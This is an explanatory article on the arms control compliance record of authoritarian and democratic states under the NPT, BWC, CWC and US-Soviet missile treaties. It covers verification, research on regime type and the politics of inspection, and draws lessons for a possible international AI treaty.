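# Compliance by authoritarian states with nuclear, chemical and biological arms control treaties, and what it implies for an AI treaty

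## What the treaties demand and who judges compliance

In an arms control treaty, states accept limits on their weapons, and usually some form of checking, in return for the same from others. Since the 1960s such treaties have covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and most of the world's dictatorships have joined them. Some complied while inspectors watched, some cheated in secret, and a few left. This record has drawn new interest because researchers now discuss a treaty to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes called "an IAEA for AI" after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear programmes. Such a treaty would mean little without China, a one-party state, so it matters how authoritarian governments have behaved under earlier treaties.

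An authoritarian state, or autocracy, is one whose voters cannot remove its rulers in free and fair elections. Such states are governed in very different ways. In a party-based regime, the ruling party's institutions constrain the leader, as in the later Soviet Union, where the party leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. In a personalist regime, one leader controls appointments, the security services and policy, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq. In a military regime, officers rule as a group. These labels fit periods better than countries, since Stalin's Soviet Union was much closer to Saddam's Iraq than Brezhnev's was. Any statistical study of regime type therefore depends on where the coder drew the lines.

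### The main treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons but forbids them to help others get them. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Each of these states declares its nuclear material and sites to the agency, and inspectors compare the declaration with records, seals, cameras and their own measurements. A state may also sign an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access, including to undeclared sites. In exchange for renouncing weapons, the non-nuclear members keep a right to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.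 According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), all but four nations take part in the treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans its parties from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It gave them nine months to destroy what they held or convert it to peaceful use. The ban depends on purpose because the technology is dual-use. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. The treaty has 189 member states but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Since 1987 the parties have also exchanged yearly reports on relevant laboratories, but no inspector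 checks the reports.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. A state that holds any must declare them and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. These inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. Any party can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another party's territory, known as a challenge inspection.

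The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their missiles through separate two-party treaties. The SALT I agreements of 1972 relied on national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection) to verify compliance. In SALT I and several of its successors, each side promised not to interfere with the other's use of these means. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and added on-site inspection, in which officials of one side visited the other's bases and factories under agreed rules. START I (1991) cut long-range nuclear forces and provided for similar inspections. New START, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and expired on 5 February 2026.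 Twelve days later, a US official said he knew of no informal agreement to keep observing the limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

### How much checking treaties contain

Inspection on the scale of the CWC or START I is unusual. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control agreements that its page *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* dates back to 1817. A team at a two-day research event that the Centre held in April 2026 sorted 128 of them by level of oversight. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, distinguish four levels:

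- verified compliance, where an independent body has access rights and can confirm what states declare;
- demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports;
- consultation, where parties can raise concerns but have no binding mechanism;
- no oversight at all.

The bottom group is the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses the same database and finds mechanisms for verified compliance in 33 treaties, which gives a rough figure for the top group. If both teams used the same coding, the top group is about a quarter of the 128 agreements, and self-reporting and consultation together make up roughly a third.

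These shares count every agreement equally, so a pact of 1817 weighs as much as the NPT. The top category is also broader than its definition. The sprint team lists the INF Treaty and START as examples of independent inspection, although under both the two rivals inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues separate inspection by the parties from inspection by an institution. In their data, two-party treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. The trend over time is probably more reliable than the shares. The sprint team counts 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

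A third team from the same event, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), tried to measure how intrusive verification is. *Trust but Quantify* scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables: the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, the provisions on national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access carry the most weight. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74), while the BWC scored 18.82. The team chose the weights, and the scores reflect what the treaty texts provide for, which can differ a good deal from what inspectors got to see. Still, the gap between the BWC and the missile treaties is too wide to be a result of the weighting. Differences in how dangerous the weapons are explain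 little of it, since a pathogen can kill on the scale of a nuclear warhead. The team attributes the gap to Washington and Moscow having equal reason and equal ability to demand access from each other.

### Keeping, breaking and leaving a treaty

A state complies when it does what a treaty in force requires, whatever its motive. A dictator who gives up a weapon because it never worked complies as fully as one who gives it up for fear of sanctions. A covert violation is a breach that a state hides while remaining a party to the treaty, and it is what most people mean when they say a government cheated.

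Much conduct falls between full compliance and clear violation. The United States and Russia both destroyed their declared chemical weapons, but each finished years after the treaty's final deadline. In 2023, Russia suspended the exchange of data under New START while promising to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Whether Russia's conduct counts as a violation depends on the duty in question. Russia openly broke its duty to share information, which removed much of the evidence on whether it kept to the warhead limit.

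The treaties permit withdrawal. A party to the NPT may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the other treaties have similar clauses. North Korea invoked the NPT's clause in 2003. Democracies use such clauses too, as the United States did when it left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Leaving openly does not itself break a treaty, though the state may have violated it beforehand, and it gives the other parties a warning that secret violation does not.

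### Who decides that a state has violated

No court routinely rules on compliance with these treaties. Under the NPT, IAEA inspectors report to the agency's Director General, and its 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Board judges compliance with the safeguards agreement, not with the NPT as a whole. Warhead design work that involves no nuclear material could therefore breach the treaty without causing any discrepancy in the inspectors' accounts.

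The parties to the NPT meet every five years to review the treaty. These conferences work by consensus, so they cannot condemn a member that objects. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without agreement, and *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) describes the same outcome in 2026.

The OPCW divides the work similarly. Its Technical Secretariat carries out inspections and establishes the facts. An Executive Council of 41 states considers doubts about compliance, and the Conference of all the parties can suspend a member's rights or refer a grave case to the United Nations. If members cannot all agree on a matter of substance, a two-thirds majority decides, so a single government cannot block a finding.

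In the Security Council, any one of the five permanent members, the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons, can veto a decision. The Council is the strongest of the bodies because it can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but the veto also makes it the easiest to paralyse. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay on another coding of the 128 agreements, argues that verification spreads the ability to see a breach, but enforcement stays with states that can use a veto to shield an ally. The Council is also the only body to which a party can take a formal complaint under the BWC. Russia did so in 2022, alleging that Ukraine and the United States were running military biological laboratories. The UN had said that March that it had no information of a violation, and in November the Council rejected Russia's draft resolution for an investigation, a vote recalled in *Россия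 не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, in the Moscow daily Kommersant.

Under the two-party missile treaties, the two governments judged each other's compliance, with no outside judge, and raised their conclusions in a standing joint commission. UNIDIR (2019), the UN's disarmament research institute, credits these commissions with settling many technical disputes and says they worked best when both governments wanted to avoid a political quarrel.

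Much of what the press reports as a finding of non-compliance comes from the US State Department. The U.S. Code's *Annual report to Congress* requires the President to send Congress a compliance report by 15 April each year, prepared by the Secretary of State with the concurrence of the head of intelligence. The latest public edition appears to be the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers America's own conduct first and then that of other states, treaty by treaty, in 51 pages. It draws on intelligence that no international inspectorate has, but it is one party's judgement on its rivals and on itself. According to Kimball's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, the 2020 edition found the United States in compliance with all its obligations and faulted China, North Korea, Iran, Myanmar, Russia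 and Syria. However, *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, holds that none of the NPT's five nuclear-armed parties, the United States included, can credibly claim to meet Article VI.

### Three limits of the evidence

Known violations undercount actual ones, and the gap is largest where checking is weakest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten parties in a hundred cheat on a treaty with inspectors, who catch eight of them, and that twenty in a hundred cheat on a treaty without inspectors, where foreign intelligence exposes four. The uninspected treaty has twice the cheating but half the known violations. A short list of proven breaches of the BWC is therefore poor evidence that states have kept it. Violations are even harder to detect in closed societies, which have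 no free press or opposition to expose a secret programme.

States also tend to join treaties they already intend to keep. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted to keep the nuclear option and never signed the NPT, so their arsenals do not count as violations. Many of the states that did sign had no weapons programme to give up. Compliance can therefore be high even if a treaty changed very little. Similarly, if governments accept intrusive inspections mainly when both sides already want the limits, as the scores for the American-Soviet treaties suggest, they may comply more because they want the limits than because they are inspected. But some governments have signed while running or planning a secret programme, and those cases show the most about what inspection can do.

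States that accuse others of violations have interests of their own. In February 2026, two days after New START expired, Ynetnews' *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026) reported the charge by a senior US official, who used it to argue that the treaty's limits no longer made sense. China denied it, and the international monitoring body said it had detected no such event. The charge may still be right, because a small muffled explosion is hard to detect. But many scientists came to doubt the American claim of the early 1980s that Soviet-supplied toxins were falling on Southeast Asia as "yellow rain", and the 2003 judgement that Iraq still held banned weapons was wrong. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that the department's 2020 report offered little evidence for its charges, while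 the administration was itself leaving arms control agreements.

Most of the states that the 2020 report faulted were autocracies on bad terms with Washington. They may well cheat more than others do, but American intelligence also watches them most closely. A researcher who compared kinds of government using only the report's list of violations could not tell how much of the pattern was due to this closer scrutiny.

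## Whether the type of government predicts compliance

The usual reason to expect more cheating from autocracies is that nobody at home can expose it. A secret weapons programme employs hundreds or thousands of people. In a democracy, any of them might talk to a newspaper, an opposition politician might ask where the money went, and a court might make officials hand over documents. A government that foresees this has less reason to start a secret programme. A dictatorship imprisons scientists who talk and keeps their story out of the newspapers.

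This argument applies less easily to nuclear weapons, because democracies are secretive about them too. Van Buuren (2025) argues in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that nuclear policy partly escapes democratic control whatever strategy a democracy adopts. Voters may also want nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2012) note in *Making it Personal* that these weapons have often been popular in France, India and Pakistan, so a government that responds to public opinion may feel pressure to build them.

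Some autocracies can arguably also make binding commitments. Most dictators who lose power are removed by insiders rather than by crowds, and insiders can act only if they can talk to each other safely. In the Soviet Union after Stalin, the secret police did not answer to the leader alone, so the men who removed Khrushchev in 1964 could plan it without him finding out. Nobody around Saddam Hussein could safely discuss removing him. A leader whose colleagues can remove him faces punishment for breaking his word. Political scientists call this an audience cost, and foreign governments that can see it have more reason to believe him.

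The evidence for this comes from military disputes between 1946 and 1999. Targets responded militarily to an estimated 48% of threats by personalist regimes, against about 27% of threats by democracies and by single-party regimes. They apparently took single-party regimes' threats as seriously as those of democracies. But making a threat and backing down from it are both public, whereas a covert treaty violation is hidden from the public, and the party elite may know of it and approve. Audience costs can therefore deter secret cheating only if insiders learn of the breach and object to it, though they should work better against open withdrawal.

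Autocrats who want to comply with a treaty have the practical advantage of controlling the people who must carry it out. They need no legislature's consent and can order the army to open a base to inspectors, though they can also reverse such orders. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. According to *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019), Barack Obama held the New START vote after the 2010 midterm elections, which gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support it, and it passed by four votes. Muammar Gaddafi needed no such vote when he gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003.

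### Personal rule and the bomb

For years, statistical studies found that regime type made almost no difference to whether a state sought nuclear weapons. Christopher Way, who had co-written two of those studies, and Jessica Weeks came to think that researchers had been wrong to compare democracies with all other regimes, because the regimes that stood out were one kind of dictatorship.

Way and Weeks measured personal rule up to 1999 with an index built from eight questions, such as whether the leader controlled the security forces himself and whether high office depended on his favour. By this measure, Mao and Stalin were personalist, but Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin were not. Because historians disagree about when nuclear weapons programmes began and ended, Way and Weeks ran every test on two existing lists of programmes. Between 1946 and 2009, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons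 in 7% of their years in power on one list and 5.4% on the other, compared with 2.1% and 2.7% for all other regimes combined.

Countries differ in other ways, so the two researchers also estimated regression models. They deliberately used few control variables. Personalist rulers start more conflicts, for instance, so controlling for conflict would remove part of the effect being measured. The researchers' main control for the danger a state faced was the number of countries on its borders, which does not depend on the ruler's personality. In the most restrictive sample, which leaves out countries with very small economies, the odds that a personalist regime was pursuing the bomb were about five times those of other regimes on one list and six times on the other. The ratios were larger in the full sample.

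These figures could still mislead, because personalist regimes are bad at completing nuclear programmes. Libya's 33-year programme never produced a weapon, yet every year of it counts as a year of pursuit. Way and Weeks therefore ran a separate test that looked only at the start of programmes. In any given year, a personalist regime without a programme was 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely as others to start one. This comparison is fairer but less certain, because it rests on 17 starts on one list and 15 on the other, and several of the estimates are not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

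Other autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies. Their estimated odds of pursuing the bomb were roughly one and a half to two times those of democracies, with margins of error wide enough to include no difference. Party-based and military regimes may therefore be less restrained than democracies, but any gap is too small to detect with so few programmes.

Way and Weeks argue that personalist rulers are more likely to seek nuclear weapons mainly because they fear a coup. A strong conventional army needs competent generals with real authority, and such generals can overthrow the ruler. Nuclear weapons put military power in the hands of scientists, who are less of a threat, and they also discourage foreign powers from removing him. He can bear the costs because no one at home can make him stop. North Korea kept spending on its programme in the 1990s while its people starved.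 The evidence on sanctions fits this explanation less well. Way and Weeks cite other research in which sanctions destabilised personalist rulers more than other autocrats, perhaps because personalist rulers depend on foreign income to pay their supporters.

A state that seeks the bomb breaks the NPT only if it has joined the treaty. On the longer of the two lists, eight of the 17 programmes began before the NPT entered into force in 1970, and seven more began in states that had not ratified it. Only Iraq and Iran began a programme as members. Four other states (North Korea, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan) ratified with a programme under way and continued it for at least some time. All six were autocracies at the time, although Way and Weeks do not class Iran as personalist. The shorter list leaves out Libya, dates the end of South Korea's programme to the year it ratified, and adds Romania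 and Yugoslavia, both communist states. The closest to a democratic case is Australia, whose programme ended in 1973, the year it ratified, according to the longer list.

This is probably the most direct evidence that autocracies have broken the NPT more often, but it is thin. Most states were autocracies in the 1970s and 1980s, so most violators would have been autocracies even if regime type had no effect. All six violators were autocracies, which is more than that would predict, but six is a small sample.

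### Treaties of other kinds

If personal rule affects compliance, the effect should appear outside the nuclear field too. Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, modelled signing and compliance together for international agreements in general, assuming that each government considers what its partner will do. Governments under "bossism", her term for a regime with a ruling party that one person dominates, were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to keep them. Other autocracies differed from democracies slightly or not at all.

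That fits Way and Weeks's finding fairly well, given that the two studies measure different conduct and classify regimes differently. The result suggests that a ruling party safeguards compliance only if its members can restrain the leader, which can change while the party's name and statutes stay the same. Chyzh also found that governments of every type were more willing to sign with a boss than with a democracy, but less likely to comply afterwards. Some noncompliance that looks like a dictator's bad faith may therefore result from distrust on both sides from the start.

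Research on support for arms control covers more states, but support is only an indirect guide to compliance. Tobias Risse analysed UN General Assembly votes from 1994 to 2016 and coded 1,178 resolutions by hand, in work that the Peace Research Center Prague summarised in 2025. States that were more democratic gave more support to limits on conventional weapons, but there was no overall link between democracy and support for nuclear arms control. Democracies were more favourable to nuclear proposals sponsored by other democracies and less favourable to those from non-democracies, which Risse attributes to selective trust.

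A vote in the General Assembly has few consequences for the state that casts it, and a state's rivalries may explain its votes better than its type of government does. *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control* (2025) uses the same kind of voting data and finds that rivalry with a major power is associated with lower support for arms control, though only among lesser powers. Rivalry and regime type overlap a good deal, as Iran and North Korea suggest, and voting data alone will not fully separate their effects.

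Another approach is to ask the officials who would have to comply. *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, which Schmid presented at the 2025 conference of the European Political Science Association, describes a survey experiment on 2,000 senior officials in ten countries, both democracies and autocracies. Each official sees hypothetical treaties whose features vary, including the subject, the means of enforcement, and how far other democracies and autocracies are complying. Comparing the answers shows which features make officials favour compliance more. The conference abstract gives no results, but Schmid and his colleagues expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than those in autocracies, especially with treaties on social and political reform. They expect the gap to narrow when a treaty is mainly technical, it respects states' autonomy, and most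 other autocracies comply with it.

An advantage of this design is that the researchers choose the treaties, so states can't select themselves into them. But it measures what officials prefer rather than whether states comply. Where the leader decides alone, the preferences of a department head in the energy ministry may not matter much, and an official in a police state has reason to be careful when answering a questionnaire.

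### Who signs in the first place

All comparisons that use real treaties face a selection problem, which the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom stated in its best-known form in 1996. They argued that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They were replying to others who had observed that states keep most of their treaties and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and his colleagues proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it moves a state from what it would have done without the treaty. Parties to a deeper treaty have more to gain by cheating, so it needs heavier penalties to hold.

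The same treaty can require much more of one member than of another. If a poor dictatorship with no reactors complies with the NPT for decades, we learn little about whether it would comply with a limit that made it give up something it wanted.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains why the treaty's effect is so hard to measure. One government may never have wanted the bomb and join for the civilian technology. Another may want the bomb but join under pressure from its allies, and then be hindered by inspectors. In a third country, new leaders with nuclear ambitions may inherit a treaty that their predecessors signed. The treaty restrains only the last two, but all three look alike in a dataset because a government that wants the bomb will say that it does not. Researchers cannot settle the question with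 an experiment because they cannot assign treaty membership at random.

This kind of selection does happen. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied the 109 states that can join treaties banning nuclear weapons from a whole region. States with militarised conflicts or nuclear-related resources, which have the most reason or ability to build a bomb, were less likely to ratify. But fear of a future conflict with a nuclear power made ratification more likely.

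Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the NPT in each year, given its circumstances, then compared years in which a state was a member with matched years in which a very similar state was not. CSIS reports that in the matched data, the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had linked the NPT to less proliferation, and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

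Matching removes only the differences that researchers can see. Two states may have the same income, rivals and reactors while the leader of one has privately decided to build a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this, and calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. That is somewhat reassuring, but a leader's secret intention could be that large a factor. The NPT probably does restrain some members, but the sixfold gap is better read as an upper estimate of its effect.

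Their figure is an average over all members, so it does not show whether the treaty restrains dictators as much as it restrains elected governments. Selection also distorts that comparison. India and Israel, both democracies, stayed out of the NPT, while Iraq and Libya, dictatorships that also wanted nuclear weapons, joined. If democracies that intend to build a weapon tend to refuse the treaty while personalist regimes sign and cheat, as Chyzh's results on signing suggest, democracies will have the better compliance record even if they want the weapon just as much.

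### Weimar Germany and the case against autocracies

The National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence research group, published the plainest statement that autocracies cheat more in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018). The report applies the same twelve questions to German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, Saddam Hussein's resistance to UN disarmament, and North Korea's nuclear programme. Its first conclusion is that authoritarian regimes are more prone to noncompliance than democracies, because they are secretive, answer to no one and have little respect for law.

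Four violations cannot support that conclusion. To compare compliance rates, one needs to know how many treaties autocracies and democracies joined and kept, but the study covers only treaties that someone broke. Koch and colleagues concede that the sample may look skewed, and answer that arms control agreements without any violation are very rare. But if nearly every agreement is violated, one needs to know which governments violate them, and a sample of violators picked for other reasons cannot show that. The study's questions also favour the conclusion. The first is whether the government's character inclined it to cheat, and the example given is that authoritarian regimes are "unaccountable, secretive, deceptive, byzantine, aggressive".

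Germany, one of the four violators, was a democracy for most of the period. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks or military aircraft. Under the Weimar Republic, which lasted until 1933, the army secretly trained pilots and tank crews at bases in the Soviet Union. Koch and colleagues write that the republic's politicians either sympathised with the army or were too weak to resist it, because of the army's popularity and the public's dislike of the treaty.

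Weimar Germany is a good test of the argument about exposure, because the press and the opposition both publicized the violation. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the army's dealings with Moscow. The Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann then denounced them in parliament, and the government lost a vote of confidence the next day. The army kept training in the Soviet Union until 1933. In 1931 a German court convicted Carl von Ossietzky of betraying military secrets because his magazine had published an article on secret military aviation. Britain and France, the main enforcers, had lost interest by 1927. Exposure occurred, much as the theory predicts, but it could not end a violation that much of the public supported and that no foreign power would punish.

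The small sample weakens some of the study's other conclusions less, because they explain how violations unfold rather than compare rates. Koch and colleagues find that governments are more likely to break agreements that others forced on them, as the victors did with Germany in 1919 and Iraq in 1991. They also think the outcome depends heavily on which side cares more, and in three of the four cases the violator had far more at stake than the states trying to enforce the agreement. Either factor could explain much of what the study attributes to authoritarian character.

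### How democracies fall short

Democracies seldom appear on lists of covert violators, but they can undermine a treaty in other ways, such as withdrawing from it. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on long-range missiles that had never entered into force. The United States also left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Treaty partners therefore have some reason to worry about a democracy's next election as well as a dictatorship's hidden laboratories.

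The NPT has done better at keeping its members. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only one country, North Korea, has ever withdrawn from it. North Korea is a personalist regime, so democracies are not the only states willing to leave treaties.

States also breach treaties by missing deadlines. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, more than eleven years after the final deadline of April 2012. The delay was partly due to democratic politics, as people living near the depots in Colorado and Kentucky objected to incineration and Congress made the army develop other methods. Russia, where local objections counted for less, finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. International inspectors could see that the United States was late, so the breach carried little risk of surprise.

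South Korea comes closest to a covert violation by a democracy. In 2004 it told the IAEA that its scientists had used lasers to enrich about a fifth of a gram of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%, which is close to weapons grade. They had also separated a small quantity of plutonium in the early 1980s. South Korea had not declared either experiment, although its safeguards agreement required it to. A military regime ruled the country at the time of the plutonium work, but an elected government was in office in 2000. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

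The amounts were far too small for a weapon, and South Korea came forward itself, a few months after its Additional Protocol took effect. The IAEA's Board called the failure to report a matter of serious concern but did not refer it to the Security Council. A researcher who counts only formal findings of non-compliance would record South Korea as having kept the treaty. Democracies on good terms with the Board's leading members may benefit from this kind of leniency more often than other states, which would make their record look somewhat better than it is.

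## How the Soviet Union came to accept missile inspectors

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections the ban needed. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three a year on Soviet territory. President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked for seven. In a joint letter to Khrushchev that April, they wrote that the difference "should not be impossible to resolve" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963), but the three governments never resolved it. The treaty they signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where a ban would have required inspectors.

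Inspectors mattered because instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In 1958 scientists from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the early American demand for 20 inspections a year to a plan to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The later figures had less scientific basis. The United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten, then to seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider five. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both the Soviet figure of three and the American figure of seven as political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept.

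A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made agreement harder. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that two to four might be enough. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev answered that he considered inspection unnecessary and had offered it only to reach agreement. He also wanted to fix the number first and leave the procedures for later, while Kennedy and Macmillan would not fix a number until they knew what inspectors could do.

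The haggling arose from a Soviet fear of spies. In November 1961 Moscow had withdrawn an earlier offer of three inspections, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site. But the Soviet fear had some basis, since his predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, had valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society to outside observers. Khrushchev also wanted to hide Soviet weakness, writing in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

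### The transparency-security trade-off

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem explains why arms control is rare in general. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer of them. A state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect it, so fear of cheating does not fully explain why such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), they argue that inspections also put the inspected state at risk, because an inspector who checks that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

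In their model, one state may arm in secret and a rival monitors it. Under an agreement, the first state refrains from arming and gets better terms in whatever the two are disputing. If the monitoring state catches it cheating, it loses those terms and may face an arms race or a war. The agreement deters secret cheating only if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

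Here k is the cost of an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and G is how much better off success would leave the state than getting caught. S is what the two states save by avoiding conflict, and so the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward. The chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded is τ. The model assumes that a successful attempt becomes known at once. (This version omits the small discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains.)

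Suppose, for illustration, that everything in dispute is worth 100. In a war the monitoring state would get 60 and the other state 30, and the fighting would destroy the remaining 10. With new weapons, the other state could get 90 instead of 30. Each attempt to build them uses up 1 and has a 10% chance of success, so an attempt is worth 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. The most the other state can lose by cheating is the 10 saved by not fighting. For its expected loss to reach 5, the monitoring state must detect about 44% of unfinished attempts.

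If satellites and spies can do that, the two states can agree without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. If satellites and spies detect only 30%, the state that might arm has to admit inspectors, in an open deal. But the monitoring state then learns things that would help it in a war, and the inspected state must be sure that it won't use them. The inspected state could also expel the inspectors and arm openly, which in this example is worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 30 − 1 = 35. A deal must therefore give it at least 35 of the 100, which leaves at most 65 for the monitoring state. If the monitoring state learns enough from inspections to expect more than 65 from a war, no division satisfies both. No deal is then possible if every inspection thorough enough to deter cheating also reveals too much.

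In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value, the states could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the monitoring as thorough as necessary.

The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is mild for large objects that take years to build and look nothing like civilian goods, but severe for small or dual-use objects and for anything a state makes or keeps near its other secrets. Inspections also reveal much more about a closed state than about a country where newspapers report on the armed forces and private companies own the relevant factories, because most of what inspectors learn in the open country is already public. An autocracy may therefore refuse inspectors even if it intends to comply, so its refusal alone is weak evidence of cheating.

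Coe and Vaynman test the theory on cases from three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because nobody could hide building a battleship for long. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection because it would have exposed Britain's low stocks of war material, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. After 1990, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces partly because they could help his enemies find and overthrow him. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on missile numbers, but they reached a similar agreement, SALT I, eight years later, once they could count missile silos by satellite. Satellite images could not show the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers instead.

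These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman selected them and judged how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said. An official who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can still complain about spying. Coe and Vaynman also acknowledge, in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself because it expected Moscow to refuse and look bad. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is better evidence. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica, where it had few military secrets, so it did not object to inspectors on principle.

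### Why Moscow changed its mind

The Soviet Union accepted inspections of troops before it accepted inspections of missiles. Since January 1984, 35 countries had been negotiating in Stockholm over measures to reduce the risk of war in Europe. Western governments wanted the right to inspect large military exercises. In August 1986 Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator, told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, that inspections would also let Soviet officers observe American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". The Politburo's political members outvoted him.

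Grinevsky announced the change in Stockholm that month (*Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks*, Los Angeles Times). Moscow then sent Akhromeyev himself to tell the conference it would accept aerial inspection, according to a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1986). Under the agreement of September 1986, the Soviet Union for the first time gave foreign powers an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep inside its territory (*Europe Security Pact Approved*, Los Angeles Times). Ronald Reagan welcomed this but said that a treaty to cut weapons would need very different inspections (Reagan Library, 1986).

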